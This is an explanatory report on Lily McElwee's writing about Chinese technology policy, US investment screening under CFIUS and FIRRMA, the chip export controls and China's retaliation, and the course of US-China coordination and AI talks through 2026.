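# Lily McElwee on China's Technology Policy and US-China AI Dialogue

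## Who Lily McElwee is and what she has written about Chinese technology policy

Lily McElwee is a scholar of Chinese foreign policy who works mainly on China's relations with the United States and Europe. She heads the Phoenix Committee on Foreign Relations, an Arizona organisation, and is a non-resident fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank where she was previously on staff. Her writing on technology is mostly about limits on trade and investment, such as US screening of Chinese investment and controls on the chip trade, and about Beijing's efforts to rely less on foreign suppliers, and it covers artificial intelligence only peripherally.

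McElwee earned a BA in political science at Stanford, then an MSc at Oxford and a DPhil there in China studies, according to her CSIS profile. Her doctoral research was on the American political debate over Chinese direct investment in information and communication technology from 2012 to 2017, according to her author page at E-IR, an international relations website. In 2019 she reviewed a book about the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei for the same site. Her own book, *Raising the Drawbridge*, is about US investment screening, and Small Wars Journal lists it as a 2026 title from Palgrave Macmillan.

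At CSIS she was a fellow and then deputy director of the Freeman Chair in China Studies, which is a research programme as well as a post. Houghton "Buck" Freeman founded it in 1994. CSIS's *Freeman Chair in China Studies* page lists its subjects as leadership politics, decision-making, the workings of the party-state, ideology, and what these mean for the rest of the world. Technology is not on that list, which fits McElwee's treatment of it as a matter of politics and foreign relations. She also co-led the joint project with the Brookings Institution that produced the January 2025 playbook on US-China coordination. By that month she was president of the Phoenix Committee on Foreign Relations, which describes her as "passionate about subnational diplomacy", meaning foreign relations at the level of states and cities.

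### The policy terms

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or require a license for it. They can keep a chipmaking machine from leaving the country, for example. Investment screening is government review, on national security grounds, of foreign purchases of domestic companies or stakes in them. It can keep a foreign buyer from acquiring the company that makes the machine. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body, carries out this review in the United States, and the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) widened its powers. In August 2023 the Biden administration added controls on American investment in China.

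De-risking means reducing dependence on China in sensitive goods and technologies without ending trade as a whole. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, popularized the term in March 2023 as an alternative to "decoupling", and Washington and the G7 soon adopted it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Bilateral and China’s External Economic and Trade Relations* (2023) described US export controls on advanced semiconductors as the policy's "most muscular expression". The term leaves largely open which goods count as sensitive and how far dependence should fall.

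The US and China have discussed AI in both official talks between governments (track 1) and unofficial talks among experts and former officials (track 2). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that the last official AI dialogue took place in May 2024 and that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental one. The unofficial talks have been steadier. Xiao's institute, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has by its own count held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with Brookings since October 2019.

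### Interpret: China

At CSIS, McElwee came closest to working on Chinese AI policy through her editorial work on Interpret: China. The project, which CSIS launched in February 2022, translates Chinese speeches, policy documents and scholarly articles into English and invites specialists to comment on them. In an early description of the project, CSIS listed Jude Blanchette, who then held the Freeman Chair, and Seth Jones as co-directors, with McElwee in support. Her later staff profile lists her as co-leader. The project's current page no longer mentions her.

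The editors weigh the standing of the author and publisher, how widely a text is cited, and where it falls in the range of Chinese debate. They choose both texts that state the official line and texts that argue for something new and might influence policy. A translation on the site is therefore evidence of what someone in China argued, but not evidence that McElwee or anyone else at CSIS agrees with it.

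*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a study forthcoming in the translation journal *Babel*, compared 335 of the project's Chinese texts with their English versions. It attributes the archive's slant more to the choice and framing of texts, which repeatedly present China through security competition and economic development, than to systematic differences between originals and translations. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the archive as a sample of Chinese opinion. But a corpus drawn from the archive can only show which themes dominate there. Determining whether Chinese policy debate at large has a different balance would require a comparison with texts that the editors passed over.

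The project's AI translations, which CSIS groups under a tag, mix official and academic writing. Among them are:

- a white paper on AI-generated content from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institution, written before the launch of ChatGPT;
- an explanation by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, of the legal principles behind its rules on algorithms;
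- news coverage of a 2023 speech by Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology, on AI as the start of a new industrial revolution;
- an article by scholars at Huaqiao University on what generative AI means for China's security and prosperity.

Two other texts are more directly relevant to US-China relations. In *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, published in Chinese in January 2024, the Tsinghua researchers Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng looked for subjects on which the official talks might make progress. A separate CSIS collection on key technologies includes Xi's April 2025 speech to a Politburo study session, in which he called for AI innovation, self-reliance and a Chinese role in setting global standards.

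McElwee did not write the commentary on any of these. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, which the project published in April 2024, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and Rogier Creemers of Leiden University responded to four of its translations about AI. The two pieces that CSIS lists under McElwee's name on the project's site are about Beijing's timeline for "reunification" with Taiwan and Chinese perceptions of America's Indo-Pacific strategy.

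### Beijing's response to de-risking

Her most substantial short piece on Chinese technology policy is the one case in which her own writing draws on the project's translations. In 2023 Interpret: China translated four Chinese articles on economic and technological rivalry with the West. McElwee spoke on CSIS's panel about them that October, *Chinese Assessments of De-risking* (2023). Six days later CSIS published *Beijing's Emerging Assessment of De-risking* (2023), a commentary she wrote alone that quotes two of the translated authors.

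McElwee argues that Beijing sees de-risking as a politer name for decoupling, and that its countermeasures give foreign governments and companies more reason to de-risk. She sorts those countermeasures into three kinds.

The first is a harder push for technological self-sufficiency. McElwee notes that this goal predates the recent US controls. China's integrated circuit strategy of 2014 and the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 already aimed to replace foreign technology with domestic technology, partly because Chinese policymakers thought that American dominance gave Washington too much influence over them. The push became more urgent in 2023. The Politburo met in February to discuss basic research as a route to self-reliance, and in March Beijing created a new body to centralise Party oversight of the effort. She cites Lu Feng, a Peking University professor who wanted a closed supply chain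 for mature chips, which are older and less advanced. Chinese producers would first stop using American equipment and materials, then all foreign ones.

McElwee argues that this push for self-sufficiency contributes to de-risking because it is part of a state-led political economy that prioritises security. Foreign firms in China face rules that keep data inside the country, weak enforcement of intellectual property and a broad, opaque security agenda. Many respond by cutting their exposure without any order from their home governments. But her argument ties self-sufficiency too closely to these problems, since a government could subsidise domestic chips and still regulate foreign investors predictably. Her evidence is stronger as a criticism of the general direction of policy under Xi than of replacing foreign chips with domestic ones, and she does hedge her claim about de-risking with "in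 some ways".

Her case is firmer for the second kind, retaliation. In February 2023 Beijing put the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Raytheon on its Unreliable Entity List over arms sales to Taiwan. In the middle of that year it announced export controls on germanium and gallium, two metals used in making chips, which observers widely saw as a response to US and allied chip controls. McElwee judged the retaliation restrained so far, but thought that even warning shots helped those abroad who wanted to depend less on China. Her precedent was from 2010, when China stopped rare earth exports to Japan for two months after Japan detained a Chinese fishing boat captain. Tokyo went on to lead the advanced democracies in thinking about economic security.

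The third is selectively courting foreign governments and firms, which she illustrates mostly with European examples. She thinks Beijing's wider foreign policy has made this courtship much less effective.

McElwee concedes that the self-sufficiency drive may succeed, and that courtship may slow or narrow the controls. The first is a large concession. *Chinese Assessments of De-risking*, by Turpin, Ghiretti and Klein, is the project's written commentary on the same four articles. In it, William Klein, a consultant, observed that all the Chinese authors expected China to eventually master even the most advanced chips. They also all assumed that the United States meant to hold China back, whatever it called its policy. A government that believes both things will not worry much that self-reliance provokes more de-risking, since it expects the controls to come anyway. McElwee makes a good case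 that Beijing is bad at deterring de-risking, but it would take a further argument to show that deterrence should be Beijing's priority.

American officials described their approach as a "small yard, high fence," meaning strict controls on a short list of technologies. In the commentary, McElwee also warned that the size of the yard would probably stay unstable, partly because many innovations have both commercial and military uses, which makes it hard to decide what to control. AI is an obvious example, though she does not mention it in the piece.

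### The Third Plenum post

Nine months later she returned to Chinese economic policy in a much shorter piece. A plenum is a full meeting of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, and the third plenum of each committee's term has usually dealt with the economy. The one in December 1978 opened the era of "reform and opening", and the one in November 2013 promised the market a "decisive role" in allocating resources. The July 2024 meeting adopted a long decision. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* counts 300 reform measures in it, to be completed by 2029.

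The decision covers AI both as an industry to build and as a risk to manage. The official English text, the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), lists AI with aerospace, new energy, biomedicine and quantum technology among the strategic industries whose "policy and governance systems" the Party means to improve. A separate clause, which an article on the Marxism Research Network quotes next to a call for stronger network security, provides for a system of AI safety oversight. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the clause alone does not show whether the Party was mainly concerned with accidents, political content or foreign threats. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) took the decision as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda.

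*Third Plenum Hot Takes*, published by CSIS, collects reactions from seven specialists, each signed separately except for one joint entry. McElwee's entry, two paragraphs long, opens with American politics. The plenum coincided with the aftermath of an attempt on Donald Trump's life and with Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, but she argues that the next administration would "sustain and enhance" trade and investment measures against China regardless. Other large trading partners were moving the same way, a trend she attributes to decisions made in Beijing. She saw little hope of change in the plenum. The Party's claim to have accomplished the 2013 reforms "rings hollow" to her, and she saw it doubling down on industrial policy, stressing national security, and treating private companies as a means to state goals such as high-tech industry and advanced manufacturing. She therefore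 expected foreign governments and companies to keep managing their risks.

Her co-authors were also pessimistic but made different points. Daniel Rosen and Logan Wright criticised the decision for offering nothing to stimulate weak domestic demand. Blanchette argued that "national security" in the text means the security of the Party's rule. Claire Reade focused on the contradiction between promising private firms equal treatment and planning to make state-owned firms bigger. Scott Kennedy conceded that the sceptics, himself included, might be wrong if the Party could produce a wave of innovation and give private firms room. Ilaria Mazzocco wrote about climate policy.

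McElwee's forecast about Washington held up, at least on trade. By April 2025 she was commenting to CNN on what its headline called Trump's "tariff onslaught" against China. Her explanation that foreign restrictions are "a function of decisions made in Beijing" is more open to question, because it leaves out influences she had described herself. In October 2023 she showed how business lobbying, coalition politics and rivalries inside governments decide how far de-risking goes. The two pieces are compatible if Chinese policy explains why governments de-risk and domestic politics explains how far they go, but the later piece is too short to make that distinction.

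Neither she nor the other six contributors mention AI or the safety oversight clause in their entries. Very little of her published work deals with AI. The ten most recent items on her CSIS profile, from May 2024 to December 2025, cover rising powers, the aims of US policy towards China, Hong Kong, the South China Sea and climate-smart farming, and none has AI in its title. Neither that list nor her page at Interpret: China includes a sustained analysis of Chinese AI regulation.

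## How the United States came to restrict Chinese investment and technology

In her 2023 and 2024 pieces, McElwee mostly took foreign restrictions as given and asked how Beijing's conduct contributed to them. Her book *Raising the Drawbridge* (2026), a history of US investment screening, examines how one of those restrictions came about in Washington. It starts from a reversal in US policy. The Obama administration welcomed Chinese money as a source of growth after the 2008 financial crisis, but in August 2018 FIRRMA became law. The book's publisher describes the law as the most sweeping overhaul of American investment rules in half a century, "aimed squarely at China".

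### Why Washington changed its mind

McElwee's *Reversed Expectations*, an excerpt from the book's fourth chapter, begins with President Obama's arrival in Hangzhou in 2016. Chinese officials changed their minds several times about the stairs for Air Force One, and Obama ended up leaving through an exit in the aircraft's belly. On the tarmac, a Chinese security official shouted at White House staff, and guards held back Susan Rice, the national security adviser.

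"They did things that weren't anticipated," Rice said of Hangzhou, and McElwee writes that many in Washington were coming to feel the same about much more of Beijing's behaviour. In the same period, she writes, Beijing was taking risks over territorial claims in its region, supporting more sophisticated cyber raids on military contractors and Silicon Valley firms, tightening censorship, cracking down on activists and building up its security apparatus. American policymakers had expected decades of trade, diplomacy and cultural exchange to produce a different China.

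This explains the loss of trust in China better than it explains FIRRMA. Only the cyber raids have much to do with who owns American companies, and Rice left office in January 2017, a year and a half before the law passed. A full explanation also has to cover business and Congress, the subjects of two later chapters, "Going Quiet: American Business and U.S.-China Relations" and "Getting FIRRMA Past the Finish Line". McElwee interviewed administration officials, congressional staff, lawyers, lobbyists and labor activists involved in the change. They are good witnesses to how the bill passed, but probably less reliable about when they changed their minds about China, because distrust later became the consensus in Washington and few of them would want to seem slow to adopt it.

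McElwee's doctoral thesis, *Shifting gatekeeping* (2021), describes two large changes between 2012 and 2017, in the volume of Chinese attempts to buy American companies for their strategic assets and in how Americans received those attempts. These changes are distinct because a surge of bids could cause more controversy even if attitudes stayed the same.

The case of Complete Genomics, a Californian maker of DNA sequencing machines, suggests that attitudes changed, because the House objected to broadly the same Chinese ties that the government had once approved. The Obama administration approved the company's sale to the Chinese company BGI in 2013. In September 2024 the House voted to shut BGI, Complete Genomics and three other firms out of US-funded research, according to a Bloomberg story in Stars and Stripes (2024). By then BGI had spun off the division that owned Complete Genomics, and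 the companies disputed that they were still connected.

Congress has tightened investment screening before without any comparable disappointment. Japanese purchases of defense-related companies prompted the first statute, in 1988, according to *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Congress passed the second in 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy operations at six American ports. Both countries were friendly to the United States, so conspicuous buying was enough on its own to make Congress act. It also contributed to FIRRMA in 2018, which the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS Reform* (2018) traces to concern about growing investment, mainly by Chinese firms, in American high-tech companies. McElwee's account of reversed expectations is more useful for explaining why suspicion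 of Chinese money kept growing after the law passed, whereas alarm about Japanese money died down.

### How a CFIUS review works

CFIUS has nine members, most of them cabinet secretaries, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. A case can go through four stages:

1. **Filing.** The buyer and seller notify CFIUS, in most cases voluntarily. They can send a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. Clearance gives them a "safe harbor" that limits later action. If they do not file, CFIUS can open a review at any time, even years after the sale, and the president can force the buyer to divest.
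2. **Review.** For a full notice, the Treasury and a second agency have 45 days to weigh the threat from the investor, the vulnerability of the American business and the consequences for national security. The Director of National Intelligence supplies the analysis of the threat.
3. **Investigation.** CFIUS takes another 45 days if it has found a risk that it has not resolved, if a foreign government controls the deal, or if the deal would put critical infrastructure under foreign control. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. It can also negotiate conditions with the parties.
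4. **Presidential decision.** The president has 15 days to block the deal. To do so he must find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security, and that no other law deals with the risk adequately.

Few cases reach the last stage. CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 full notices in 2025 and imposed conditions on 25. In seven cases the parties abandoned the deal because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms. Presidents have issued only 11 prohibitions since 1990, but four concerned semiconductor companies. The latest, in 2026, prohibited HieFo's purchase of EMCORE's chip business.

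### What FIRRMA added

Before 2018 CFIUS could review a purchase only if it might give a foreigner control of an American business, so an investor could avoid review by buying less. FIRRMA extended CFIUS's powers to some smaller stakes in businesses that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS* (2020), CFIUS can review such a stake if the investor gains any one of these:

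- access to important technical information that the company has not made public;
- a seat on the board, or the right to send an observer to it;
- a part in substantive decisions about the business, other than by voting shares.

FIRRMA also covers some land deals near ports and military bases, and it made filing mandatory in certain cases. Members of Congress debated whether to single out particular countries for greater scrutiny. The regulations name none, but they exempt some investors from a few close allies.

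The term "critical technologies" links investment screening to export controls. CFIUS uses existing export control lists rather than drawing up its own technology list. The definition in *Critical technologies*, from the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), refers to the United States Munitions List, which covers weapons, and the Commerce Control List, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. FindLaw's *Critical technologies* (2025) reproduces a parallel definition from the CFIUS pilot programme, which also includes "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

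CFIUS's reach therefore grows when the Commerce Department adds to its controls. Commerce added, for example, software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure used in very advanced chips. It found that the software met the criteria of section 1758, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. This made any American company that develops the software a critical technology business for CFIUS's purposes.

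Export rules also help determine when investors must file. At first, filing was mandatory for investments in critical technology companies in 27 industries. In May 2020, the Treasury proposed basing the requirement instead on whether the company would need US authorization to export its technology to the investor. It issued a final rule that September, according to the Department of the Treasury's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*.

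Suppose a private Chinese venture fund offers to buy 8 percent of an American company that designs advanced AI chips, and asks to send an observer to board meetings. In 2017, CFIUS normally could not have reviewed this deal, because such a small stake without a board vote does not give the fund control. Today it can, because the chip designs count as a critical technology and the fund would have a board observer. Since the company would need a license to send its designs to China, the parties must also file with CFIUS. A full notice could take 105 days to reach a presidential decision, or 120 with the extension. CFIUS might well clear the deal on condition that the fund gives up the observer and sees no technical documents. The fund would then have a passive stake, which FIRRMA does not cover.

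| What the Chinese fund buys | Before FIRRMA | After FIRRMA |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of the shares | CFIUS can review; filing is voluntary | CFIUS can review; filing is mandatory |
| 8 percent and a board observer | Normally outside CFIUS's powers | CFIUS can review; filing is mandatory |
| 8 percent, with no board role, technical information or say in decisions | Outside CFIUS's powers | Outside CFIUS's powers |

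An AI developer is a less certain case, because it counts as a critical technology business only if something it makes is under export control, and a general-purpose chatbot may not be. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted Chinese access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed American models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). CFIUS could still have jurisdiction because of the developer's data, for instance if the developer holds health or location records on more than a million people.

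### The chip controls and China's answers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened export controls on chips in three main rounds.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restated the purpose, which was to hold back China's military modernization and surveillance without unduly interfering with commercial trade. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by cutting the speed of the link between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and selling the slower versions in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its language model.

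In October 2023 BIS changed the test to a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which brought the slower versions under control too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fewer cores but uses high-bandwidth memory, whose speed suits the chip to running AI models. The third round of controls, in December 2024, covered this memory and more types of chipmaking equipment. BIS also added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, whose members can receive listed American goods only under license. Nvidia could see from each threshold what it could still sell, which is one reason BIS had to keep revising the controls.

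China has responded by restricting exports of materials. In December 2024, Beijing tightened the controls on gallium and germanium that McElwee had described in 2023, banning most sales of both metals, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In 2025 it also held back export licenses for rare earth magnets, which many American manufacturers need. Chinese regulators have also used antitrust law. In September 2025 they announced that Nvidia had broken the terms on which they had approved a deal in 2020, including a commitment to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

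China won concessions by withholding export licenses for magnets. In 2025 BIS told makers of chip design software that they needed licenses to sell to China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms. In August it approved sales of the H20 to China, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that the rare earth controls "spooked" Washington into a technology détente. By June 2026 the United States had also relaxed its controls on a more advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, but Beijing, which wants its data centres to buy more than half their chips domestically, had not yet approved imports.

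In late 2026 Washington is still tightening China's indirect access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced Nvidia chips have been able to rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. The rule requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). It took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule had tried to close the same gap, so the administration has revived part of a policy it dropped in 2025.

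Beijing has suspended its ban on selling the metals but has not repealed it. The suspension was first set to last a year from November 2025, and Beijing has now extended it by only two months, to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Beijing announced the extension a week after a summit between Trump and Xi. Sales to American military users remain forbidden, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), and the suspension does not cover rare earths. The short extension lets Beijing bring the ban back soon if the trade truce fails.

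### McElwee on controls and retaliation

McElwee has published no full analysis of the chip controls. The closest title among her 2026 posts listed by PCFR, her Phoenix organisation, is "Beyond Chips", but that post is about Taiwan's new office in the city. The only sources for her views on the controls are the 2023 commentary on de-risking and brief remarks to reporters about related issues.

The House passed a bill against BGI and other biotech firms with only 81 members opposed, even though Chinese companies had lobbied against it. McElwee told Bloomberg that such bills directly affect business even if many never become law, because they create "a pretty uncertain environment" for Chinese firms that want American partners. This matches her earlier point that companies reduce their exposure without waiting for orders. With export controls, though, uncertainty can also help the target. BIS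 takes time to write its rules, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese firms may use the warning to stockpile chips and equipment.

The other came in April 2025, when US tariffs on Chinese goods were about to reach at least 104 percent. In *Trump's tariff onslaught against China launches a battle*, Collinson reported for CNN on McElwee's view of how the contest might look to Xi. She suggested he would think China was doing well enough on "technological resilience and self-reliance", and might also believe it had "retaliatory tools" that would be costly to the United States.

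He would have been right about the tools, as the exchange over magnets showed within three months, but less so about self-reliance in AI chips. Bresnick writes that Huawei will reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The exchange over magnets also complicates McElwee's 2023 argument that retaliation encourages others to depend less on China, because the United States first responded by making concessions. Retaliation may still have that effect over several years, as it did in Japan after 2010.

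### What the restrictions are meant to achieve

If Washington will lift a control in return for magnets, it is fair to ask what the control was for. In October 2024, in *Defining Success*, Blanchette and McElwee asked more than 20 specialists a broader version of that question, whether the United States should define an "end state" for its China policy. Some people in this debate want the United States to win the competition, while others want it to manage the competition, avoid conflict and strengthen international rules. The essays give their contributors' views, which are not necessarily those of McElwee, who was an editor.

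Susan Shirk (2024), who was the State Department official responsible for China from 1997 to 2000, argues in *Concrete Goals and Strategic Bargaining with China* that Washington should name specific Chinese actions it wants to change and tie both penalties and rewards to them. She wants this instead of primacy or open-ended competition. Her precedent is the 1990s, when negotiations backed by the threat of sanctions helped persuade China to stop spreading nuclear and missile technology. She faults the technology restrictions because Washington has not connected them to particular misconduct and they keep spreading to new sectors. Beijing therefore sees them as containment and works harder at self-reliance. Shirk would link the restrictions on chips and AI to China's military intimidation of its neighbours, and offer to reduce them if the intimidation eased.

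People who want to win the competition have little reason to accept that offer, because the lead itself is their goal. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, came close to this view when he said the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible", a statement Shirk criticises. Bresnick, who is not a contributor to the collection, makes the military case for keeping a lead. Chinese procurement documents show the armed forces seeking American-designed chips, and models trained on them, for tasks such as targeting and decision support. He calls export controls a "delaying tactic" that gives the Pentagon time. He also thinks China will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, because Beijing knows the United States could cut off the chips again.

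The two sides disagree about whether the danger is China's behaviour or its capability. If it is behaviour, the United States wastes leverage by imposing controls that no Chinese concession can lift. If it is capability, Shirk's bargain has a serious weakness, because China could resume its military pressure in a week but the United States could not take back chips it had already sold. Her approach therefore suits restrictions that Washington can quickly restore, such as licenses for software updates or access to rented computing, better than it suits large sales of hardware.

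The 2025 negotiations show that Beijing will bargain over technology restrictions, as Shirk's approach requires. But each government mostly got back what the other had recently taken away, and the exchange did not cover China's treatment of its neighbours. Some former US officials objected to trading national security decisions for commercial concessions at all, saying Washington had previously refused to do so.

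Shirk also addresses the subject of McElwee's book, suggesting that the United States could admit Chinese investment in certain sectors with security protections, as it did with Japanese investment in the 1980s. CFIUS already has the legal authority to approve a deal with conditions and monitor compliance, but it would be harder to find enough members of Congress who trusted a Chinese buyer to comply.

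## How rivals can cooperate, and what that implies for US-China AI talks

Shirk's bargain would ease restrictions on chips and AI in exchange for changes in China's conduct. McElwee has also worked on a more modest idea, that the two countries can cooperate on particular problems while the restrictions stay in place. She set it out with Ryan Hass and Ryan McElveen, both of Brookings, in *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition* (2025). The playbook covers health, food and climate, but does not discuss AI.

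### Where the playbook comes from

CSIS and Brookings started the project in November 2022 with money from the Gates and Hewlett foundations. They wanted to find out what blocks collaboration between the two countries, especially among scientists, foundations and other non-state actors, and to develop what Brookings calls "a playbook of best practices". They began by commissioning four case studies:

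- **Smallpox.** Nellie Bristol, a journalist, studied how the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate the disease. The Soviet Union kept importing cases from neighbouring countries, and the United States was spending heavily on a vaccine with sometimes severe side effects. Both also wanted the prestige.
- **Arms control.** The historian Melvyn Leffler examined US-Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons and other matters. He found that American presidents sought it where it suited them, for instance to avoid war or slow the spread of nuclear weapons.
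- **HIV/AIDS.** Jennifer Bouey, an epidemiologist at the RAND Corporation, covered US-China work from 2002 to 2018. The SARS epidemic had exposed gaps in China's health system, and American researchers gained data they would have struggled to collect at home.
- **Ebola.** Gayle Smith, a former head of the US Agency for International Development, described the response to the 2014 outbreak in West Africa. The Obama administration wanted to end it quickly and needed Chinese resources.

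The project also held workshops with American and Chinese experts. In March 2024 it ran a track 2 meeting in Bellagio, Italy, on climate-smart agriculture, or farming that copes with climate change and contributes less to it. The organisers chose the subject as a fairly hard test, because members of Congress were worried about Chinese purchases of American farmland and Beijing wanted to import less American food.

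The meeting lasted four days, whereas most track 2 meetings last one or two. The organisers scheduled walks and small groups, and dropped the agenda when other topics proved more productive. Participants settled on four areas for joint work: farming in dry regions, food waste, common measures of agriculture's effect on the climate, and alternative proteins.

All four historical cases are successes, which limits what they can prove, because a condition present in every success might be just as common in failures. The failure to cooperate on a Covid-19 vaccine, which the playbook mentions only briefly, would have made a useful fifth case. Bellagio has a similar weakness, since many participants already knew each other and leaders in both countries had publicly favoured cooperation on the subject. The meeting also produced ideas for joint work, which is much easier than getting governments to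 carry them out, so it is better evidence about how to run a meeting than about whether governments will cooperate.

### What the playbook recommends

Hass, McElveen and McElwee make three observations based on this work. The political climate affects how much non-state actors can do together. Cooperation is safest where someone can show both governments that it serves their national interests. Track 2 meetings need a new format, with more time, repeated contact and informal conversation. They are unsure whether neutral locations help, since Singapore is much closer to China than to the United States, and Italy requires visas for Chinese visitors but not for Americans.

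The first observation makes the HIV/AIDS and Ebola case studies weaker precedents, because the HIV/AIDS work began, and the Ebola response took place, when Washington still favoured engagement with China. The Cold War cases match the present more closely.

The first of the four recommendations is to normalise coordination amid competition. Some American officials and analysts fear that asking for China's help gives Beijing leverage, or that cooperation will make Washington less willing to accept friction over Taiwan or export controls. The playbook argues that working together on a specific problem does not stop either country from competing elsewhere. That is true in principle, but the critics worry about what officials will do in practice, and the playbook offers little evidence about how officials behave.

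Second, leaders should choose priorities and use summits to force action. Officials in both governments are suspicious of coordination, so they are unlikely to start it themselves. But a leader who has made a promise will not want to arrive at the next summit without having kept it.

Third, the two governments should find venues that both accept, because neither likes to support an initiative led by the other. They could not work together on a Covid-19 vaccine, but both gave substantial support to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance.

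The fourth recommendation is to connect track 2 to official channels. Officials tend to state positions without explaining their reasons, which former officials and scholars can discuss more freely. These discussions are useful only if each side believes that the other reports back to its government. Chinese experts also take a professional risk when they propose new ideas that officials have not asked for, so this recommendation depends heavily on the second.

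### The fentanyl example

The playbook's main evidence for using summits is cooperation against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that traffickers make largely from Chinese chemicals. In October 2023 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer pressed Xi in Beijing to curb the flow of these chemicals. A month later Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco to cooperate more closely on law enforcement, and in November 2024 they reviewed progress in Lima. American deaths from fentanyl fell over this period, and Hass, McElveen and McElwee conclude that the process "has saved U.S. lives".

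Overdose deaths from all drugs fell from about 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024, according to provisional federal figures. But the twelve-month total had peaked around the middle of 2023, before Schumer's trip, and China's new controls on three precursors took effect only in September 2024.

The fall in overdose deaths has several other plausible causes. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale without a prescription in 2023. Treatment became easier to get, and many of the people at greatest risk had already died. Fentanyl also became less pure, and opioid deaths fell in Canada too, so a change in supply probably played some part. Chinese enforcement could have contributed to that change, but so could decisions by Mexican producers. The cooperation may well have saved lives, but the playbook shows only that deaths fell during it.

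The example is better evidence that summits can get officials working, and the work has continued. After the September 2026 summit, the United States welcomed Chinese export controls on two more precursors, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But Trump had also applied pressure by imposing tariffs over fentanyl in early 2025, which he halved that November after Xi promised to do more.

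### The official AI talks

Hass, McElveen and McElwee have not applied the playbook's conditions to AI talks, so applying them here extends their argument. McElwee does not seem to have written about the AI dialogue, but in an August 2024 interview with the German broadcaster DW she discussed why US-China talks in general continue.

At their November 2023 summit, where they made the fentanyl agreement, Biden and Xi also agreed to hold government talks on AI. The delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials protested against US technology restrictions, which the US had said it would not negotiate. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round. But in Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

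One summit led to lasting cooperation on fentanyl but only a single meeting on AI, so leaders' attention alone is not enough. One likely reason for the difference is that Washington had a specific request on fentanyl that required Beijing to give up fairly little, while on AI Beijing wanted relief from restrictions that Washington considered essential to its security.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart AI talks. On September 20, officials discussed AI during trade talks in New York led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI discussion in one sentence. China's commerce ministry later described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

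Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments announced a standing AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts the exchange "in November".

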